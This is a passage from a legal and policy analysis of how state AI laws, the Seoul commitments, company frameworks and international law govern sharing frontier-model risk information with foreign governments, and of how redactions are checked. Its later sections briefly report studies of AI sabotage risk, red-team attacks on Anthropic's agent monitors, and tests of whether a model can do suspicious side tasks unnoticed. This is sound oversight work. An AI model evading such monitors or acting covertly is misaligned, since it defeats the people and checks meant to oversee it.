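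The New York law applies regardless of where a company has its headquarters. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that it covers models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state. A Chinese or French developer that met the thresholds and served New Yorkers would have to publish a framework too, which would benefit readers in third countries.

The greatest difference for foreign governments is who may receive the confidential material. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows the AI office to send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. One factor the office may consider is the need to coordinate with "other governmental agencies or other entities". The Act does not define these terms or mention foreign governments.

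Foreign governments arguably qualify as "governmental entities" under New York's law. Legislators aligned much of the final version with California's SB 53 but did not adopt its list of recipients, which suggests that they wanted more freedom over who could receive information. The office is also part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the New York branches of foreign banks and is used to dealing with regulators abroad. But when a state legislature writes "governmental entities", it usually means American ones, and a cautious official would hesitate to send another country a summary of a company's unreleased capabilities without asking the federal government. The office may take national security into account, and nobody can compel it to share anything. Still, New York's law gives countries such as Kenya or France a reason to ask, which California's does not.

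New York will receive these summaries on a tighter schedule than California. Its guidance makes them due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless the office agrees to another timetable. The office may also adopt rules that require developers to report or publish more. A new research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review frameworks. If the centre publishes its evaluations, foreign readers can use them to check the developers' own accounts, but the law does not guarantee publication.

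New York's bill originally required developers to hire outside auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of the published documents, though the developer can insist that the review take place on its premises and forbid copying.

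Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted version, so readers abroad will initially see about as much as the Illinois Attorney General, which is unusual for this kind of document. However, the auditor examines whether the developer has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to follow its own framework, so the auditor could find full compliance with a framework that tolerates a great deal of risk.

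Illinois also requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which should help a ministry with few staff compare many reports.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 21, 2024, called for sharing confidential details with governments before these laws did. In the same text, companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish safety frameworks. Under the seventh commitment, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". They "should still share" the more detailed information with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

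This wording could cover foreign governments, because "including" makes home governments only examples of trusted actors. But the company decides whom it trusts and what is appropriate. The confidential part is also weaker, using "should" where the public part uses "will".

The commitments define a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. Nine of the sixteen first signatories are based in the United States, and the others are in South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Canada, France and China. None is based in the United Kingdom, which announced the commitments together with South Korea. Google DeepMind has its main office in London, but the signatory is Google, whose home government is the US government.

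Outsiders can check whether companies kept the public part of the pledge. Each company was to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Ten months after that deadline, METR counted frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. China's Zhipu.ai, one of the original signatories, was not among them.

The confidential part is much harder to check, because the public learns of a private briefing to a ministry only if the company or the ministry mentions it. A few cases are known. American developers have treated at least one foreign government as a trusted actor by letting the UK's AI Security Institute test their models. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a model and Anthropic did not, yet both could argue that they had kept their word, because each had shared what it considered appropriate.

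SB 53 does not ensure that developers share even with their home government. It requires them to send the internal-use summaries to a California agency, which is not a home government as the commitments define it. A developer could therefore file every summary on time and tell the federal government nothing.

### What the companies' own frameworks promise

Two older frameworks show how much depends on the wording. In its October 2024 framework, Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's baseline standard. The recipient, trigger and duty were clear, and the promise did not cover foreign governments. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said it would "aim" to share information with appropriate government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public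 safety. That wording might include a foreign government such as Kenya's, but the commitment was much weaker, and Kenya would struggle to show that the company had breached it.

The triggers for notice also differed. Anthropic's depended on the protection a model needed, so notice was due even if the safeguards worked. Google DeepMind's applied only to unmitigated risk, so a model with dangerous capabilities and good safeguards might never lead to notice. A foreign government planning its defences would prefer Anthropic's earlier trigger, because it may have little time left to prepare once a developer concludes that it cannot contain a risk.

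Both companies have since revised their frameworks, and a promise in one version may be missing from the next. The firmest commitments to a foreign authority are outside the frameworks, in the Model Reports that OpenAI and Anthropic must submit to the AI Office because they signed the EU Code, which Meta did not. For Zhipu.ai, the only government the Seoul commitments name as a trusted actor is China's.

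Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 assessment of twelve frameworks suggests how well companies had written down such promises. It placed transparency under risk governance, together with decision-making, audits and board oversight. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that combined the best practices among the twelve would have scored 75%, the highest such figure in any of the four areas. This counts against the argument that it is too early to ask for more, because for most of what the assessors looked for, at least one company had already made a commitment.

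These scores don't measure how well companies share information with foreign governments. A company could earn governance points by appointing a risk officer or involving its internal auditors while telling foreign governments nothing. The scores are also out of date. They cover frameworks written before SB 53 took effect, when no American law required companies to publish one, and Anthropic's overall score of 34% is for a framework it has since replaced with version 3. The assessors had already found that companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and noted that without a published log of changes, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible adjustment from backtracking.

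### Whether a pledge can be withdrawn

For the most part, the Seoul commitments were of little value to foreign governments, because they are voluntary and allow companies to change their approach as long as they publicly explain why.

SB 53 lets California fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once it appears in the published text, whoever it benefits. Suppose a developer wrote that it would warn the health ministries of every country where it has customers within a week of a model reaching its upper biological threshold. If it failed to do so, California's Attorney General could probably seek a penalty on behalf of the state, even if all the ministries were abroad. New York will be able to seek similar penalties from January 2027, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026.

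This works only if a court can tell that the company has broken its promise. That is fairly easy when the promise includes a deadline and a named recipient, but nearly impossible when it is qualified by "as appropriate". Companies also know that firm wording now carries a legal risk, so their lawyers have a reason to soften it. The laws may therefore make promises more reliable but also rarer or vaguer.

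A company can still withdraw a promise by amending its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A foreign government could rely on a promise for up to a month after the company dropped it, but would then learn of the change and have a written justification to dispute. This requirement partly provides the log of changes that Stelling and colleagues found missing. Developers below the revenue threshold have no such duty.

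The state laws could be repealed or replaced. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note. A federal statute could end both the duty to publish and the penalty for breaking a published promise, unless Congress wrote them into it.

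## What states owe one another under international law

Companies can rewrite their pledges, and Congress could override the American state laws. A duty under international law would be more reliable for foreign governments, because a country cannot escape it by changing its own statutes. No treaty deals specifically with warnings about dangerous AI models, so any duty to give them has to come from customary law, the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Customary law generally binds every state, even without a signed agreement.

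### The no-harm rule

Under the no-harm rule, a state must take due care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm in other states. The rule goes back to a dispute over a metal smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes caused damage across the border in Washington State. A private company ran the smelter, but the United States brought its claim against Canada. The arbitrators held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another. They limited this to cases "of serious consequence" supported by "clear and convincing evidence", as quoted in *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2025). Canada had to pay compensation and prevent further damage from the smelter.

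The duty to warn comes from the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, did not establish who had laid the mines, but it inferred that Albania must have known about them. In 1949 it held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. It based the duty on "elementary considerations of humanity" and added that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

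Albania knew about particular mines in a particular strait. The nearest AI equivalent would be an American government that learned an escaped agent had got into Kenya's power grid and said nothing. A finding that a model might help someone, somewhere, make a pathogen is much less similar to the facts of the case.

Dasgupta and Gupta would extend the duty to any state that learns of a coming disaster, wherever it originates. The UK, which tests American models, would then have to warn Kenya if it discovered an imminent danger to it. But Dasgupta and Gupta present this only as an emerging norm, and the established duty still falls on the state where the danger originates.

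### A duty of conduct

A state can comply with the no-harm rule even if harm occurs, provided it tried hard enough to prevent it, a standard known as due diligence. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) describe it as the care expected of "a good Government". The Commission is a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up to codify and develop international law. Its commentary calls for more care as the hazard grows and more from rich states than from poor ones, and it requires governments to keep up with technology. The United States, which hosts most frontier developers, would have to meet the highest standard.

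The commentary draws on the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872. A private shipyard in neutral Britain built a warship that the Confederacy used against American merchant ships. Britain argued that it owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators disagreed and said that Britain had overlooked its obligation to amend inadequate laws. By the same reasoning, the American government could not excuse a failure to supervise AI developers on the grounds that Congress had passed no law.

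The United States could argue that California, New York and Illinois have regulated the developers, and that there is no agreement on what more a good government would do. The commentary treats accepted international standards as a necessary reference point, and frontier AI has few. A foreign government could cite the EU's and South Korea's rules as examples of what is feasible, but two recent sets of rules are weak evidence of a worldwide standard.

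### The 2001 articles

The International Law Commission's 19 articles turn the general duty into a procedure, but they are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), the lawyer in charge of the topic when the Commission finished the articles, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly only "took note" of them. The Commission's index page, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The articles therefore bind states only where they reflect customary international law. The general duty of prevention in Article 3 does, but details such as a six-month waiting period have a much weaker claim to be custom.

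The articles call the country where the activity takes place the "State of origin". These are its main duties:

| Article | Duty of the state of origin |
|---|---|
| 6 | Require its own authorisation before the activity begins |
| 7 | Base that decision on an assessment of possible harm abroad |
| 8 | Notify states likely to be affected, send them the assessment and the available technical information behind it, and wait up to six months for their response |
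| 9 | Consult them on request about preventive measures |
| 11 | Give documented reasons if it rejects another state's request for notification |
| 12 | Exchange relevant information for as long as the activity continues |
| 13 | Inform the public likely to be affected and ascertain its views |
| 17 | Give notice of an emergency "without delay and by the most expeditious means" |

Under Article 7, a developer may carry out the assessment itself, as it does for a system card. But the government must then have an authority evaluate the assessment and must accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. The assessment must also cover possible harm abroad, because other states need to know what the activity could do to them. A system card would hardly meet this requirement if it left a Kenyan official to work out what a weapons finding means for her country.

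Article 8 is poorly suited to the pace of AI development. It depends on a government being able to withhold authorisation while its neighbours review the documentation, but none of the three American state laws requires approval before a release. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 about two months after Opus 5, so a six-month wait could last longer than a model remains the company's newest.

Article 11 would be more useful to Kenya. A state that has not been notified can request notification if it documents reasonable grounds for believing it is at risk. The commentary requires more than a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension", and a developer's own published finding that a model can help make known weapons would be a good start. If Kenya was not satisfied with the answer, the two governments would have to consult. During the talks, if Kenya asked, the host government would have to arrange feasible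 measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. If the talks failed, the host government could still let the activity go ahead as long as it took Kenya's interests into account.

The duty in Article 13 to inform the public and seek its views extends to people in other countries. A government that cannot practicably reach them directly may go through their own government. Published system cards provide some of the information, but nobody asks Kenyans, for example, for their views before a release. According to the commentary, informing people without hearing their views would defeat the article's purpose.

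Article 14 allows the state of origin to withhold information that is "vital" to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The commentary calls this a narrow exception. The state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can, including a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. Washington could therefore withhold the details of how a safeguard works, but not the fact that a model had crossed a weapons threshold. The article does not mention information hazards, so a government that feared a pathogen recipe would leak would have to argue that national security was at stake, which would usually be easy.

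### Software and "physical consequences"

Article 1 covers only activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". The International Law Commission chose this wording to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. That exclusion should not rule out a cyberattack that kills patients by cutting the power to a hospital, but the commentary also requires that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the harm result from that quality. For example, the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons explodes by accident, because the materials are explosive, but not the risk that someone uses the weapons in a war.

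Misuse of a model probably falls outside the articles on this test, because a person who makes a pathogen with a model's help resembles the army that uses the stockpile. A model that escapes and damages other people's systems is more like the accidental explosion. Even then, the host government could object that a file of numbers has no physical quality. Kenya could reply that models run on physical machines, but so does nearly everything else in a modern economy, much of which the article is meant to exclude.

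A foreign government can avoid the physical test by relying directly on custom, which Article 18 leaves intact. The Corfu Channel principle refers to the rights of other states and has no such test. But states disagree on whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. Under a voluntary UN norm, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. In 2021 the United States told the UN that it had not identified the state practice that would make due diligence a general obligation.

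The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a topic of its own in 2025. Its first report on the topic, by Penelope Ridings, acknowledges a lack of clarity, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The main question lawyers now ask is set out in the description of a lecture by Ridings on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast. They ask whether the ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change opened the door to a general duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or whether due diligence remains only a standard of care attached to more specific duties. If a general duty exists, it will matter much less whether software is physical.

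### Significant and foreseeable risk

The articles cover a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. Catastrophic risk from AI belongs mainly in the second group. The deaths of more than 50 people, the threshold in California's law, would easily qualify as "significant" harm, which only has to be more than detectable. The probability is harder to establish. The International Law Commission considers the combined effect of probability and magnitude but gives no formula, and Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment "low" without giving a number.

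An activity is risky if a properly informed observer would have seen the danger, even if the people running it underestimated it, so the developer's rating does not settle the matter. Governments also have a continuing duty to identify such activities on their territory. The American government could not plead ignorance just because California's law sends the summaries on internal use to a state agency and not to Washington.

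System cards make it even harder for a government to claim it did not know about a risk. Anthropic has publicly said that it treats Opus 5.5 as having passed the lower of its two weapons thresholds. The American government could answer that the safeguards keep the remaining risk small. The dispute would then be about how well the safeguards work, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

### When any state could be affected

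The articles define the "State likely to be affected" as the state or states in whose territory the risk exists. Because the definition does not require a state to be more exposed than others, a literal reading would make almost every country a state likely to be affected by a model that could help start a pandemic. The United States would then have to notify more than 190 governments and consult any that asked.

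The commentary describes most activities as likely to involve "a few States", but it includes two ways to handle larger numbers. A government that cannot identify every state at risk beforehand must notify the rest once it identifies them. Where information affects many states, governments may exchange it through a competent international organisation. For AI, a single channel open to all governments would be more practical than a separate procedure with each one, and it would not change the substance of the duty.

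The state of origin can also be hard to identify. If a company trains a model in Texas and runs it from a data centre in the Gulf, both countries have jurisdiction over part of the activity, and the commentary requires each to comply. The country hosting the data centre might know very little about the model. Pemmaraju recalls that developing countries raised a similar concern during the drafting, when they objected to a proposal to presume that a government knows the risks of whatever happens on its territory. They had the Bhopal disaster in mind, in which India suffered the deaths while a company headquartered in the United States controlled the plant and understood its risks.

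If every state is at risk, it is also unclear which of them may bring a claim. States owe some obligations, called *erga omnes*, to the international community as a whole, so any state can have a legal interest in them. The ban on genocide is one example. The International Law Commission decided in July 2026 to study how to identify such obligations and their legal consequences. Nobody has established that the duty to warn about AI is one of them.

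### The comparison with solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering raises many of the same difficulties. Under the best-known proposal, aircraft would spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. One country could do this alone, and it could disrupt the monsoon on another continent. No treaty specifically governs solar geoengineering. In *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, Sulyok (2025) argues that customary international law already limits it, even before any harm occurs. She also says that people acknowledge the role of existing law more readily for AI than for geoengineering.

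Sulyok distinguishes two sides of the duty. Courts have consistently enforced the backward-looking side, which concerns harm that has already occurred. The forward-looking side requires states to prevent harm, and she finds no judgment that has held a state in breach of it without material harm. She considers this side just as binding, and more important where harm is irreversible.

The record is somewhat better for the procedural duties. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica had breached international law by building a road along a border river without first assessing the environmental impact, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. A government that wants information about AI risk needs this kind of ruling more than a finding that a model should never have been released.

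The legal case against geoengineering is stronger than the case against a frontier model in two respects. Spraying particles obviously has physical consequences, and its risks are better documented. The UN's climate panel has made high-confidence statements about the harm that would follow if a country suddenly stopped spraying, while much of the evidence on AI models comes from their developers. The case against a frontier model is easier to make in one respect, because a cyberattack or an epidemic hurts people and property inside states. Pemmaraju notes that the drafters could not readily fit harm to the global commons, such as the open ocean, into the articles.

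Politics has so far restrained geoengineering more than any lawsuit has. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, Switzerland withdrew a proposal on further geoengineering research after African countries objected. Those countries did not have to prove foreseeability or a physical link.

### The argument from precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to regulate the risk that AI causes human extinction. Their argument relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences. They write that experts disagree on the probability of extinction but generally agree that it is not zero. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law and, combining it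 with the right to life in human rights law, conclude that states must act now.

The legal status of precaution is the most contested point. Following the 1992 Rio Declaration, the International Law Commission's commentary describes precaution as "a very general rule of conduct of prudence", which is much weaker than a duty to pass a particular law. The Declaration also concerns environmental degradation and calls for "cost-effective measures". In a 1990s trade dispute over hormone-treated beef, the United States maintained that precaution is an approach, not a principle of customary law.

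A risk that is merely "non-zero" is also a weak basis for a legal duty, since opponents can reply that many technologies carry such a risk. The argument needs at least a credible account of how the harm could occur. For AI, proponents can cite the developers' own risk reports, which analyse loss of control at length.

Under the right to life, states owe duties mainly to people within their jurisdiction, and the United States interprets its main human rights treaty as applying only on its own territory. This limit matters a great deal for a smaller catastrophe abroad, but it may matter less than usual for extinction, because a government cannot protect its own residents from extinction without protecting everyone else too.

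Druzin and colleagues also write that existing rules do not address the threat of extinction. That is less true now that California's law and the EU's Code of Practice both cover loss of control over a model. A host government could argue that such rules already satisfy any duty to regulate. Even if a court accepted every step of Druzin and colleagues' argument, it would have found only a duty to regulate, and Kenya would need a further argument to get a copy of the risk report.

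### What companies owe, and to whom

All these duties bind states, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot themselves breach the no-harm rule. When a private company carries out a hazardous activity, the International Law Commission limits the state's obligation to setting up an appropriate regulatory framework and applying it. A company owes information to foreigners only if the domestic law of its home country or of a place where it sells requires it, or if it has promised the information in a contract.

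Victims abroad therefore depend on national courts. Article 15 forbids a state to discriminate by nationality, residence or place of injury in granting access to its courts. An American court should therefore treat a Kenyan claimant as it would an American one, though this helps little when the law gives neither of them a clear claim.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, explains why cross-border claims over AI harm are difficult. Courts must first decide which country has jurisdiction and whose law applies. Standards of compensation differ, and courts in some countries have far fewer resources than in others. Claimants also struggle to show how an opaque system caused their loss, and who was at fault when several companies were involved. In Tran's example, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model, and the chatbot gives patients false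 information. The local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

A catastrophe could cause more damage than any single country could pay for. Tran considers strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, and pooled compensation funds like those in other industries. She does not propose a specific scheme because she sees substantial political and economic barriers to agreement while states treat AI as an arms race.

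### What a foreign government could claim today

A foreign government would have its strongest claim if the host government knew of a specific danger to the foreign country and did not warn it. If American officials learned that a model was attacking Kenyan hospitals, Corfu Channel would support a duty to warn Kenya at once, whatever the status of the 2001 articles. Kenya would still have to prove what the officials knew, though it would help that the Court was willing to infer Albania's knowledge from the circumstances.

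A foreign state could argue that the host state must assess and regulate frontier models. The *Alabama* arbitration and the Costa Rica ruling support this claim, while the "physical consequences" test and the American position on cyberspace weigh against it. A claim to receive the risk documentation before a release would probably fail, because it depends on the procedural details that are least established as customary law. A state seeking compensation after a disaster would have to prove both that the model caused the harm and that the host government had failed to take due care.

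Kenya might also have nowhere to bring its case. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance in 1986, and China has not given one. Kenya might also gain little by winning, since the Court in the Costa Rica case considered declaring the breach a sufficient remedy for the missing assessment. The General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change, and no single country could block the request. The opinion would not be binding, but it could settle whether the duty to prevent harm extends to software.

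Sending a diplomatic letter modelled on Article 11 would be much easier. Kenya could quote the system card, explain why it believes itself at risk, and ask for either the assessment or documented reasons for withholding it. Washington could ignore the letter without much legal risk. But customary law develops from what states ask of one another and how they respond. Ridings has requested examples of state practice for her second report on due diligence, and a few such letters and their replies would give her some on AI.

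## What is redacted or withheld, and how it can be checked

If the US government answered a letter like Kenya's, it would probably send a document with passages missing. The Kenyan ministry would want to know who removed them and why, whether other readers had received more, and whether anyone independent had compared the redacted version with the full one. The developer usually makes the cuts, and nobody has to approve them in advance.

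Readers can tell that a developer redacted a passage only if the developer marks the cut, for example with a black bar or a footnote. They can't tell from the report what evidence the developer never put into it, so rules on redaction cover only part of what readers don't see.

### Grounds for a cut

Developers often cite trade secrets. A passage on how a company filters its training data, for example, could help a competitor copy the method.

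A company also has to protect its own systems. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A risk report that described such a vulnerability before the company fixed it would help an intruder.

Redacting information hazards makes the most obvious sense in biology. A developer can publish a model's score for evading gene-synthesis screening, such as Mythos 5.1's, without naming the pathogen involved.

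National security differs from the other grounds because a government may decide what to withhold. If officials test a model against classified knowledge of nuclear weapons and share the result with the developer, the developer may not be free to publish it.

Who could safely read redacted text depends partly on why it was redacted. A health ministry that doesn't build AI models could read most trade secrets without harming anyone, provided it kept them confidential. But if the text names a pathogen that gets past screening, a leak from any reader would be dangerous.

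### What California and the EU require

SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, lets a developer redact its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States", or to comply with federal or state law. Information hazards fit under public safety, which has no geographic limit.

Under SB 53, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the redacted text for five years. The law does not require anyone to read that text, though keeping it would help the Attorney General in a later case. A developer could redact any part of a published document, even the result of a risk assessment, if it could show that this was necessary.

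In the EU, what developers can redact depends on who will read the document. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), they give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. They cannot redact this version to protect trade secrets or limit information hazards, so if the report names a pathogen, the office should receive the name. EU confidentiality rules bind the officials who receive the report, and the office can specify a secure channel for delivery.

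The public gets at most a summary, which signatories publish only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can skip it for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the summary must still include high-level descriptions of the assessment's results and of the safeguards.

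California is stricter here than the Code, whose rule on public summaries does not require developers to mark or justify removals. A developer covered by both would need to explain its redactions in any document it publishes to comply with SB 53, and readers in Europe and Kenya would see the same explanations.

### What the national security exception covers

The Code lets developers withhold passages from the AI Office if redactions "are required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject". This exception doesn't limit which country's laws count, so a company that operates in several countries might be subject to more than one set.

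Because of the word "required," the exception applies only when the law obliges a developer to withhold information. A request from an American official to keep a finding from Brussels would not be enough, nor would a statute that merely allowed the developer to stay silent. But if the United States classified a test result, or lawfully ordered the company not to disclose it, the developer could remove it from the Model Report and still comply with the Code.

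A home state can therefore keep from the EU anything its national security law forbids the company to disclose. This could include a weakness the model found in military software, a government test result that contradicts the developer's own, or even the most important finding, such as that a model has crossed a weapons threshold. The Code sets no minimum information that the company must give the AI Office despite such a law, and a state could widen the exception by changing its law.

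The rule doesn't require the developer to tell the AI Office that something is missing, or to name the law. The office could ask in a formal request for information, and the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer. But secrecy laws sometimes forbid a company even to acknowledge what it is withholding. The exception is in the Code, not the AI Act, so it doesn't clearly protect a company from a request under the Act. An American order could then forbid a developer to give information that the EU demands.

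The Code requires developers to give the AI Office their safety frameworks unredacted, with no exception for national security. But they must include outside evaluators' reports in the Model Report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A developer can usually waive a confidentiality duty that an evaluator owes it, but not one that it owes to a government that tested the model. The Model Report could therefore omit an unfavourable government test result even if no national security law applied.

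### What reviewers found behind Anthropic's redactions

METR has compared the redacted and full versions of two Anthropic reports and published its conclusions. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave METR both versions and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions.

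METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any disagreement METR had with the report. Anthropic had removed technical details of how it filters data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. It said this was to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR found the redactions relatively small, marked where they occurred, and justified on balance.

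One set of redactions did affect METR's assessment. The report relied partly on Claude Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and on Opus 4.1 being close enough to Opus 4 for the same conclusions to apply. Anthropic had redacted the supporting evidence, which included an estimate of the growth in "effective compute" (how much computation it would have taken to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms). Anthropic added a summary on METR's recommendation. METR thought it right to keep the details secret, but it had to trust Anthropic's estimates because it could not directly verify them. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement on this point.

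The second comparison involved a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counted five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic attributed four of them to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

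METR learned more from questioning Anthropic than from the redactions. It asked more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and some of the answers appear only in METR's review. For example, a scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though a basic human check suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest. An experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and its results probably overstated the model's ability. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave such material out of the report.

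In February 2026 Anthropic issued its first risk report under version 3 of its framework, which lists a redacted appendix in its contents. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the section on whether models could automate research and development. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in that section, but the section relied heavily on evidence that readers could not see, including a survey of 16 employees. METR called the report's evidence inadequate to establish that the risk was very low. It agreed with that conclusion only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the model's months of public use.

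Anthropic's 186-page August report, which covers February to July, contains an unusually frank disclosure about biological misuse. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic revised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message people sent in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards.

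Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the testing transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

A reader abroad can learn from this how long the safeguard failed and on what scale, without learning anything that would help someone make a weapon. The reassurance is harder to check because Anthropic's model chose the transcripts and Anthropic's staff read them.

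METR reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research in October and November, but its list of publications includes no review of the weapons section. It did not review the February report's two weapons sections either, and said in its review of the research section that it lacks expertise in chemical and biological weapons. Its findings that redactions were justified therefore don't cover weapons, the subject developers have the strongest reason to redact.

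### One finding, four readers

Suppose a Californian developer that has signed the EU Code finds that its new model could help with biological weapons. It voluntarily gives the full text to the American government, sends a Model Report to the AI Office, and publishes a redacted version. Kenya has no treaty or contract that entitles it to more than the published version, so its government reads the same text as the public.

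| Passage in the full text | American government | AI Office | Kenya's government and public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can significantly help a science graduate make a known pathogen | Receives it | Receives it | Receive it |
| It helps most with one step, which the text names | Receives it | Receives it | Cut for public safety |
| The filters stop 97 of 100 test requests but miss a certain phrasing | Receives it | Receives it | Receive the score without the phrasing |
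| The developer trained the filters by a new method | Receives it | Receives it | Cut as a trade secret |
| A government laboratory got past the filters far more often, using classified methods | Receives it | Cut under national security law | Cut under national security law |
| The remaining risk is low | Receives it | Receives it | Receive it |

All the readers learn that the model can help make a known pathogen. Kenya can respond by tightening checks on DNA orders and preparing its laboratories for an outbreak. Without knowing which step the model helps with, Kenya can't focus on the specific equipment or materials an attacker would need. Withholding the training method hardly affects the country, because a health ministry wouldn't use it.

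Kenya also sees that the filters stopped 97 of 100 requests, but it cannot judge whether the withheld phrasing is obscure or something any frustrated user would try. The AI Office can judge this because it has the phrasing and can ask for more examples of what the model produced.

Every reader sees the conclusion that the risk is low, but only the American government has seen the evidence against it. The AI Office might carefully read everything it received, agree with the developer, and never learn that another laboratory got a much worse result. Kenya has less information overall but knows that it is reading a redacted document. Publishing one sentence saying that unpublished tests gave a less favourable result would help both without revealing the classified methods.

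### Do cuts hide weak evidence?

For the passages Anthropic marked, METR's two comparisons don't support critics' suspicion that developers redact whatever would embarrass them. METR read those passages and concluded that publishing them would do little for transparency, and its overall view of the risk was close to Anthropic's. Sato, who works at METR, also wrote that METR's conclusions in one of its own evaluations weren't affected by any of the cuts made after OpenAI reviewed it. Those cuts included longer extracts from a model's reasoning and details of a checklist.

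The critics have a better argument about the employee survey. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met its threshold for automating research. The system card acknowledged that five had originally given answers less favourable to that conclusion. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. METR later learned that one of them had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. The lowest probability participants could choose was "<50%", so an answer from someone who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as evidence of low risk.

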